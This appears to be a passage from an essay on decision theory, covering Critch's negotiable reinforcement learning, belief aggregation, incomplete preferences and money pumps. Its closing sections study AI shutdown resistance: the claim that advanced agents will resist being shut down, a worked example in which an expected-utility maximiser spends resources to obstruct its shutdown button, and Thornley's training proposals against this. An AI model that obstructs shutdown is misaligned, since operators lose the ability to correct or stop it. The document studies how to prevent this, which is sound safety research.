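So far, Alice and Bob have agreed about the chances. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) drops this assumption. Its motivating case is two nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. Each party judges a plan by the expected utility it calculates from its own utility function and its own beliefs about what the system will observe.

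The system can choose between plans at random before it starts, so the separation argument applies and an efficient plan maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an average under the first party's beliefs and E₂ an average under the second's. As with a single agent, we can split this sum into one term for each observation. If the system has made observation o, choosing action a contributes

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a].

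Each party's weight is now multiplied by the probability the party gave to the observation. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probabilities of states in the same way. Suppose two parties start with equal weights and give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the event occurs, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If it does not occur, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9.

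In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green, although neither cares about the colour.

| Plan | Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs | Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 |
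| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| Toss a fair coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |

The second plan is in effect a bet on the cake's colour, and both people prefer it to splitting the cake. If their weights start equal, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20. If the weights had stayed equal, splitting would have scored 20 and giving the whole cake to either person 15, so the robot would have split it whatever its colour. Critch proves that no fixed weights can give both people 27.

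When the members have the same beliefs, each observation multiplies all their weights by the same number, so their relative weights do not change. The plan then maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's formula.

Critch counts a plan as efficient if no other plan is better for both parties. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use the stricter definition, which also rules out any plan that could be improved for one party without making the other worse off. They still allow a weight of zero, which repeats the mistake of asking only for "some prior". A plan that puts all the weight on Alice might deny Bob something she doesn't care about.

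The robot also acts like a single reasoner who is unsure whether Alice's beliefs are true and her wishes should count, or Bob's beliefs are true and his wishes should count. The weights are its probabilities for these two possibilities, and it updates them by Bayes' theorem. Critch calls the variable that distinguishes these possibilities a fiction, since Alice and Bob may each keep questions of fact separate from questions of value.

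### Whether members should accept the bet

Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob each expect to lose 7 by refusing the bet, which is a good reason to accept it. But accepting can lead to severe losses. If they disagree in the same way about a second, independent event and Alice is right again, her weight rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%.

Demski compares this with *futarchy*, Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and bet on which policies will achieve them. People who bet badly in Hanson's system lose money but keep their votes, whereas in Critch's they lose their share of control. Demski thinks this may be too harsh, but he gives an argument for allowing it. Members who want to bet away their influence will look for ways around any rule against it, and giving new influence to those who have lost theirs would weaken the incentive to bet sensibly.

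He also notes that someone who gets nothing from a group has no reason to cooperate with it. Critch and Russell likewise say that such contracts could help negotiations only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. A nation that had lost nearly all its influence over a shared system might well try to leave or sabotage the arrangement. Both parties should allow for this when calculating their expected gains.

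The gain also depends on Alice and Bob still disagreeing after they talk. Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and does not want to revise its own beliefs. If Alice learns that Bob has evidence she lacks, she should take his opinion into account. If they talk and both conclude that red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth only 15 to each of them, and they should split the cake.

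Critch lists other problems that a practical agreement would have to solve. A party might misreport its beliefs or utilities to get a better deal. An efficient plan can also be unfair, since it can serve only one party. The parties have to negotiate the starting weights, and each will compare the result with what it could get on its own.

### Trying to reason as one person

A group might prefer a single probability for red and a single utility for each way of dividing the cake. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that when two expected-utility maximisers differ in both beliefs and utilities, hardly any compromise with one prior and one utility function respects all the preferences they share.

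The cake example shows why. To respect every shared preference, the group must value each plan at a weighted sum of the members' own expected utilities. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, the group values a whole cake for Alice at 30w, a whole cake for Bob at 30(1 − w) and a split at 20.

Under another plan, the members split the cake if it is red and toss a coin for it if it is green. The members and the group all value the split at 20 and the toss at 15, so each values the plan at 15 plus 5 times their own probability of red. The group's value matches the weighted sum of the members' values only if its probability of red is the weighted average of theirs, p = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w).

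With this probability, the group values the bet on the colour at

30[pw + (1 − p)(1 − w)] = 27 − 48w(1 − w).

But both members value the bet at 27, so the weighted sum is also 27. The group values the bet at 27 only if w is 0, when it adopts Bob's beliefs and utilities, or 1, when it adopts Alice's. With equal weights, it values the bet at 15 and splits the cake, although both members would rather bet.

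If the members have the same beliefs, this problem disappears and Harsanyi's formula works. It also disappears if they have the same utilities. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models*, consider experts who have the same loss function but different priors. They show that combining the experts' decision rules can produce a dominated rule, and recommend averaging their priors instead. Suppose one factory inspector thinks that 90% of lots are good and would always accept, while another thinks that 20% are good and would always reject. Tossing a coin between their rules is dominated by accepting a lot only if the unit tested from it is sound. Averaging their priors gives 55%, and the dominating rule is optimal for that prior.

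Critch's theorem doesn't contradict the 1989 result, because his group does not need a single probability for red. The group adds Alice's expected utility, calculated with her probabilities, to Bob's, calculated with his. We can rewrite this sum with a probability of 1/2 for red, but the group's utility must then give Alice a weight of 0.9 if the cake is red and 0.1 if it is green, so the group cares about the colour although neither member does. Other probabilities would fit the same choices if we rescaled the utilities, as with a single agent, so 1/2 need not be the group's belief.

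Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane returned to the problem in 1991, in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*. They allowed utilities to depend on the state, as long as the utilities could still be identified, but the conditions for a compromise remained very restrictive.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The impossibility result is less troubling if a group may sometimes ignore what its members all prefer. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) argues that it may. Alice wants the bet because she expects a red cake, and Bob wants it because he expects a green one. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, because they agree on what to do but not on why. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

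Mongin argues that an observer who decides for such people needs a reason to prefer one option, and can't get one from their preferences alone. He does not claim that they are irrational. The observer must also look at the members' reasons, which conflict here. Whatever probability p she gives to red, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. These values add up to 30, so at least one of them is below 20. By the observer's beliefs, then, at least one of the two would do better if they split the cake.

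This is a strong objection to an official who imposes the bet because everyone favours it, but a weaker one if Alice and Bob make the bet themselves. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle, which concerns preferences, from the democratic principle that a unanimous decision by citizens is legitimate. Critch's parties are negotiating over their own system, so they may be entitled to take a gamble that an outsider should not choose for them.

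In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a narrower principle, under which the group must follow a shared preference only when all members give the same probabilities to the events involved. The group then no longer has to follow its members' shared preference about the bet on the cake's colour. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, explain that under this principle the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its prior is a weighted average of their priors.

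With averages of this kind, the group's probability can depend on whether it averages before or after updating by Bayes' theorem. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.1, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time indicates red. Their updated probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.31, which average 0.64. But if the group averages first, it starts at 0.5 and updates to 0.8. Franz Dietrich's 2021 version avoids this mismatch by using a geometric average. The odds on red are 9 to 1 for Alice and 1 to 9 for Bob before the reading, and 36 to 1 and 4 to 9 afterwards. The geometric average of their odds rises from 1 to 4, so the group's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same result as averaging first and then updating.

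Pivato and Tchouante think that no theorem about fairness should settle what a group believes, because combining opinions is a question about evidence, not an ethical question like how to weigh people's interests. So they restrict the Pareto principle to plans that depend on events to which everyone assigns almost the same probability. One such event might be whether a distant decimal place of tomorrow's temperature is even. This restricted principle is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and it leaves the group free to form its beliefs in some other way.

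Yves Sprumont takes the opposite course. Pivato and Tchouante report that he keeps the full Pareto principle and accepts that the group's decisions will not be consistent with maximising subjective expected utility. Under his approach, the group takes the bet that Alice and Bob both want, but it can no longer justify that choice by a belief about the colour of the cake.

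## Agents with incomplete preferences

An agent has *incomplete* preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. For example, someone may have no preference between a career in music and one in law, and still have none after the law salary rises slightly. If she had been indifferent, the raise would have made her prefer law. A committee whose members each hold a veto can also be unable to rank two options. The complete class theorem does not cover such agents as it stands, because it represents the result in each state by a single number, and any two numbers can be ranked. Whether these agents must choose dominated plans matters in debates about advanced AI, where people use results like this theorem to predict how future systems will behave.

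### The argument about advanced AI

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from the mere absence of vulnerabilities. Many writers on AI safety have since made an argument of this form:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.
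3. So it will be possible to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy here is a plan for a series of choices. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers who accept the conclusion usually add that such agents will seek resources and resist being shut down. One objection to this further step is that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines the same argument and suggests that finding out what goals, if any, an AI system is likely to have sometimes matters more than modelling how it decides.

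The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the first premise in 2023. He examined the theorems that people cite for it and found that none of them states it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that certain axioms are equivalent to maximising expected utility, but do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominance, but it assumes that the agent's preferences over results in each state are complete and transitive.

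Thornley describes the theorems correctly, but a defender of the premise can still argue for it without a theorem, for example with a money pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the whole project depends on his pump for completeness.

### The egg and the album

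Thornley distinguishes an unranked pair of options from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

Let A now be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but does not rank B against either. She starts with A and may swap it for B. If she does, she may then swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with A− when she could have kept A. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of example in 1997.

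In this pump, the agent's preferences don't require her to make either swap, whereas in the ice cream pump she prefers each new flavour to the one she has. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up A, she refuses A− and keeps the album. She does not prefer A− to the album, so refusing does not leave her with something she likes less.

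He also proves that the policy never forces her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could force her to act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X, while she preferred Y to Z. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. She would have foreseen that giving up X could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept it.

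If she does not know which trades are coming, she may turn down an option and then find that only worse ones are left, so she cannot follow the policy. Thornley would then blame her lack of information, which can also lead an agent with complete preferences to make trades she regrets.

The policy does not cover the opposite case, where an agent misses a gain. Let A+ be the egg with two dollars. Suppose she has A and may swap it for B, and then B for A+. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps A when she could have had A+. She has still followed the policy, because she has not turned down anything better than A. Thornley later proposed a broader rule for this case, under which she should compare whole sequences of trades, discard any whose outcome is worse than that of another available sequence, and choose freely among the rest.

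### Keeping what one has

Economists had considered a simpler remedy long before. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), first circulated in 1986, drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. The agent then has a set of priors, and prefers one gamble to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior. Bewley also assumes *inertia*, which means that the agent leaves her current position only for something she prefers.

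Inertia protects the agent at the first step, where she keeps the egg and the dollar, whereas Thornley's policy protects her at the second. Inertia also explains why people seldom bet on their disagreements. Two of Bewley's agents will bet against each other on an event only if the lowest probability that one of them considers possible is higher than the other's highest.

If the agent applied inertia to every offer separately, she would refuse the album and never reach A+. Bewley avoids this in the first version of his theory by requiring her to choose an undominated plan for all the offers she foresees. She uses inertia only for offers she did not foresee. He calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" and does not claim that rationality demands it.

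One of Bewley's examples shows why foresight matters. A woman borrows money to spend now and will repay it from a future income that could be low or high. She thinks the probability of the low income is between 1/6 and 1/3. If someone unexpectedly offers her insurance against it, she may refuse, because buying it raises her expected utility if the probability is 1/3 and lowers it if the probability is 1/6. But if she had foreseen even a small chance of the offer, she could have borrowed slightly more and planned to accept the insurance if it was offered. That plan is better than her original one under every probability she considers. Bewley concludes that it was not rational for her to ignore the possibility of an offer.

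Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) separates the two kinds of failure. An agent is *unexploitable* if her preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if, in addition, she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when her preferences merely permit it. Keeping A when she could have had A+ is a failure of opportunism. Petersen proposes that at each point the agent consider the plans that are acceptable to her and avoid any that was dominated by another of them at an earlier point. Following this rule never requires her to choose against a preference, and he proves that it makes her opportunistic, even under uncertainty, if she works backwards from her last choice.

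### A market that refuses free gains

John Wentworth applied the distinction to groups. In *Why Subagents?* (2019) he argued that any preferences without cycles over finitely many options can be represented by a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. Two members, one who cares about money and one who cares about sentiment, are enough for the egg and the album. Nobody can drain such a committee's resources, because every change it accepts leaves each member at least as well off. Wentworth said that financial markets, like these committees, are very hard to exploit but in general have no utility function, since what they accept depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

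Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice ranks a holding of p peppers and m mushrooms by p²m and Bob ranks it by pm², so Alice cares more about peppers. If Alice has 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, and Bob has 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, each values one more mushroom at about 3 peppers. An outsider now offers 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms. Accepting would raise Alice's score from 288,000 to 324,000 but lower Bob's from 12,000 to 9,000. A market in which Alice owns nearly everything would therefore accept the offer, and a market in which Bob owns nearly everything would refuse it, even though the price of a mushroom is 3 peppers in both.

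The AI researcher Nate Soares replied that the market looks inconsistent only because this description leaves out who owns what. A market can reasonably treat peppers for Alice and peppers for Bob as different things. Wentworth answered that the market still lacks a utility function even when the description includes ownership. For example, the market refuses an offer that takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and it also refuses one that gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob, because each offer would leave one of them worse off.

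Soares agreed that to have a utility function, a system must take free gains as well as be impossible to pump. But he thought capable traders would take such gains. If Alice and Bob accepted both offers and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off, so people who want more peppers have a reason to find such an arrangement. He conceded that many existing systems are worse at collecting guaranteed gains than at avoiding guaranteed losses, so his claim is mainly about very capable agents.

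### Contracts about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. Soares changed Wentworth's mind on this question. In the paper's example, David and John share a pizza and may get offers to exchange it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
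|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

No utility function describes the pair's preferences. As a pair, they rank anchovy neither above nor below mushroom or pepperoni. If unranked pizzas had equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would have the same utility, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

In a simplified version, John and David start with an anchovy pizza with probability 3/4 and a mushroom pizza with probability 1/4. If they have mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, which John vetoes. If they have anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni, which David vetoes. Before they know which pizza they have, they could sign a contract to give up these vetoes.

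| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives his up, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The second contract is bad for David because it exchanges anchovy for pepperoni too often. The third leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, so both gain 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a randomised contract of this kind is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and does not rank a third against either. They show that a utility function describes the preferences if there is no such trio. They conclude that undominated behaviour implies maximising a utility function after all.

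The argument is an informal sketch with acknowledged weaknesses. David and John look only one trade ahead when they veto an offer, yet plan far ahead when they sign the contract. They must also have the same beliefs about which offers will come; otherwise there may be no probability of David's concession that suits them both.

Thornley's answer concerns the one-step veto. An agent who compares whole plans would not have refused both offers, because the plan in the third row dominates refusing both. She gets the benefit of the contract without changing her preferences. If she does not know that a better plan is available, she sees no reason to complete her preferences. A designer or a training process that looks further ahead than she does could complete them for her, but Thornley points out that designers could also choose not to.

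Wentworth objected that even a far-sighted agent will often not know which offers she will receive. Thornley replied that she can then treat a choice as a lottery over what it might lead to. Suppose the egg's owner thinks that if she swaps A for the album, she has a 50% chance of being able to exchange the album for A+. She would then compare A with an even chance of A+ or B. Although A+ is better than A and B is no worse, this doesn't require her to accept the swap, because B is unranked against A rather than at least as good.

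Treating unranked results as equally good leads to a cycle. Let B+ be the album plus a dollar and B− the album minus a dollar, and suppose such small changes never settle her choice between the egg and the album. A fair coin toss determines the result of each gamble.

| Option | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Album | B | B |
| First gamble | A+ | B− |
| Egg with a dollar | A | A |
| Second gamble | B+ | A− |

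Each option in the table is better than the next if the coin lands one way and unranked against it if the coin lands the other way. The second gamble compares with the album at the top in the same way, so a rule that always favoured the option with the one clear advantage would lead her through the options in a cycle.

### Weights for a whole plan

The separation argument can settle part of the dispute. Suppose an agent judges results by several criteria that she cannot weigh against each other. She prefers one plan to another only if it is at least as good by every criterion in every state, and better in at least one case. We can give each pair of state and criterion its own coordinate. The proof for finite problems never depended on what the coordinates stood for, so it still applies if she has finitely many plans to mix and values known odds at their average on each criterion. Write Uₖ(s,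 d) for the expected score of plan d in state s by criterion k. A plan is then undominated exactly when there are positive weights w(s, k), which sum to one, for which it maximises

Σₛ Σₖ w(s, k) Uₖ(s, d).

The weights in each state sum to that state's prior probability. Dividing each weight by this sum gives its criterion's weight in the utility function for that state. So the plan maximises expected utility, although the utility may depend on the state.

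Suppose the egg with one dollar (A) scores 4 for money and 1 for sentiment, the egg with two dollars (A+) scores 5 and 1, and the album (B) scores 1 and 4. After a fair coin toss, the agent chooses between A and B if the coin landed heads, and between A+ and B if it landed tails.

| Plan | Average for money | Average for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| A if heads, B if tails | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B if heads, A+ if tails | 3 | 2.5 |

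The first plan is dominated, although neither of its choices goes against a preference. This is true whatever the exact scores, because both plans give her the album half the time and the second gives her an extra dollar the other half. Thornley's original policy does not prevent this mistake, because she never chooses anything worse than an option she has turned down. To avoid it, she has to compare complete plans.

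If the coin is replaced with an event of unknown probability, such as rain, each state has its own coordinates. The first plan is then no longer dominated, because it scores higher for money if it rains. One set of weights that supports it is 0.4 for money and 0.1 for sentiment if it rains, and 0.1 for money and 0.4 for sentiment if it stays dry. Money then counts four times as much as sentiment in the rain and a quarter as much in dry weather, although the agent doesn't care about the weather. No fixed relative weight for money would support the plan, because choosing A over B requires money to have at least half the weight, and choosing B over A+ requires it to have at most 3/7.

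Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* proves a similar result about preferences. Nau drops completeness from the axioms that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann used to derive expected utility, and shows that a convex set of expected utilities represents preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. The utilities in this set may depend on the state, but at least one member of the set combines a single prior with a single utility function. Representing the preferences using only such pairs requires a stronger axiom.

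The first premise of the argument about AI is therefore close to true of a single plan for a finite problem that the agent foresees, because whatever undominated plan she picks, some expected-utility maximiser could have picked it too. The premise is not true of her preferences. Before she chooses, both the egg and the album are acceptable, and she has no weights that settle which to take. Her choice of the egg today is optimal only if money gets at least half the weight, and her choice of the album in a separate problem tomorrow is optimal only if money gets at most half. Adding a dollar to either need not change how she chooses.

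### Whether the gaps last

If every undominated plan fits some set of weights, an agent might gradually start to behave as if her preferences were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. He and Eric Chen argue that it is harmless for offers the agent foresees. They imagine a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will eat the hay, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

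Unforeseen offers, however, can restrict the agent's choices. Suppose she has given up A for the album and is then unexpectedly offered A−. She must refuse it to avoid ending up with something worse than A, although she has no preference between A− and the album. Petersen proves a limit on such restrictions. Suppose her options fall into groups, with every pair ranked within a group and no pair ranked across groups. If her preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, she will always have a free choice among at least as many options as there are groups, however many decisions she faces.

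In the discussion of the post, Wentworth objected that this protects the system's free choice at the start, which is of little use to someone who wants an AI system to accept being switched off. That person cares about what the system does after it has chosen a plan. A system might have no preference between a future in which the button is pressed and one in which it is not, pick one at random at the start, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome.

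Thornley has also acknowledged that nothing in an agent's preferences need stop her from closing a gap between two options. An agent who prefers X to Y usually has a reason to keep that preference, because without it she would make choices she now considers worse. But if an agent with a gap between X and Y came to prefer X, she would take X when offered both, and she has no objection to that now. Thornley called this a serious limitation and was unsure whether anyone could overcome it.

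### An AI system with no preference about its lifespan

The dispute began to matter in practice when Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to switch off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a 2024 theorem of his about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It also assumes that the agent prefers higher chances of better lotteries, plans by working backwards and satisfies a weakened form of independence. Such an agent acts on its preference between the lotteries it faces with and without shutdown. If it thinks it can do more good while running, it will prevent shutdown, and if it thinks the opposite, it will cause it. Designers who want an agent that does neither would have to remove the preference.

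*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) recommends training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens until the system shuts down. The agent would rather do well than badly in a trajectory of a given length, but has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. All the trajectories of one length thus form one of Petersen's groups.

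A gap of this kind does not by itself answer Wentworth's objection, so Thornley combines it with further conditions to derive a stronger property, which he calls *Neutrality+*. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Suppose a system will achieve 5 units of its goal in a short run and 50 in a long one, and assigns a 90% chance to its operators shutting it down early. By giving up 1 unit, it can reduce that chance to 10%.

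| Action | Average by the system's beliefs | Average with equal weights on the two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| Spend 1 unit to obstruct it | 44.5 | 26.5 |

An ordinary maximiser obstructs the shutdown button. A neutral agent that gives the two run lengths equal weight leaves the button alone, because obstruction would leave it 1 unit worse off at either length. For the same reason, it would not give up 1 unit to prevent a power cut that would end its run early, and its owners might regret that. Thornley argues that such agents could still be useful.

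Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a training method for this. They trained simple agents in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares) with a reward that shrinks each time an agent repeats a trajectory length. If each earlier choice of a length cut its reward by 10%, for example, an agent that had chosen the short run twice and the long run once would earn 81% of the full reward for another short run and 90% for another long one. An agent does best by varying the length and performing well in each run. The agents learned to pursue their goals effectively and to choose between lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the same training to other reinforcement-learning agents and to language models.

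Random choice is only weak evidence of a gap. An agent that was indifferent between two lengths might also choose at random, and Bewley remarks that choices cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability. Thornley's test with the extra dollar can distinguish them if the choice is repeated. A tester could record how often a system picks the short run, raise the reward for short runs slightly, and see whether the frequency changes. An indifferent system should switch to the short run every time, while one with a gap should go on choosing both. The tester would need many trials, because a noisy system with a weak preference might pick the short run 55% of the time, which is hard to tell from 50%. Even a clear result would not show whether the system would keep the gap if it could change its own preferences, which a simple gridworld agent cannot do.

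Thornley's proposal starts from incomplete preferences, but a neutral agent is still a kind of expected-utility maximiser, though the weights it gives to the two lengths are not its beliefs. In the example, it is 90% sure that it will be shut down early if it leaves the button alone, but it chooses as if the two lengths were equally likely whatever it does.
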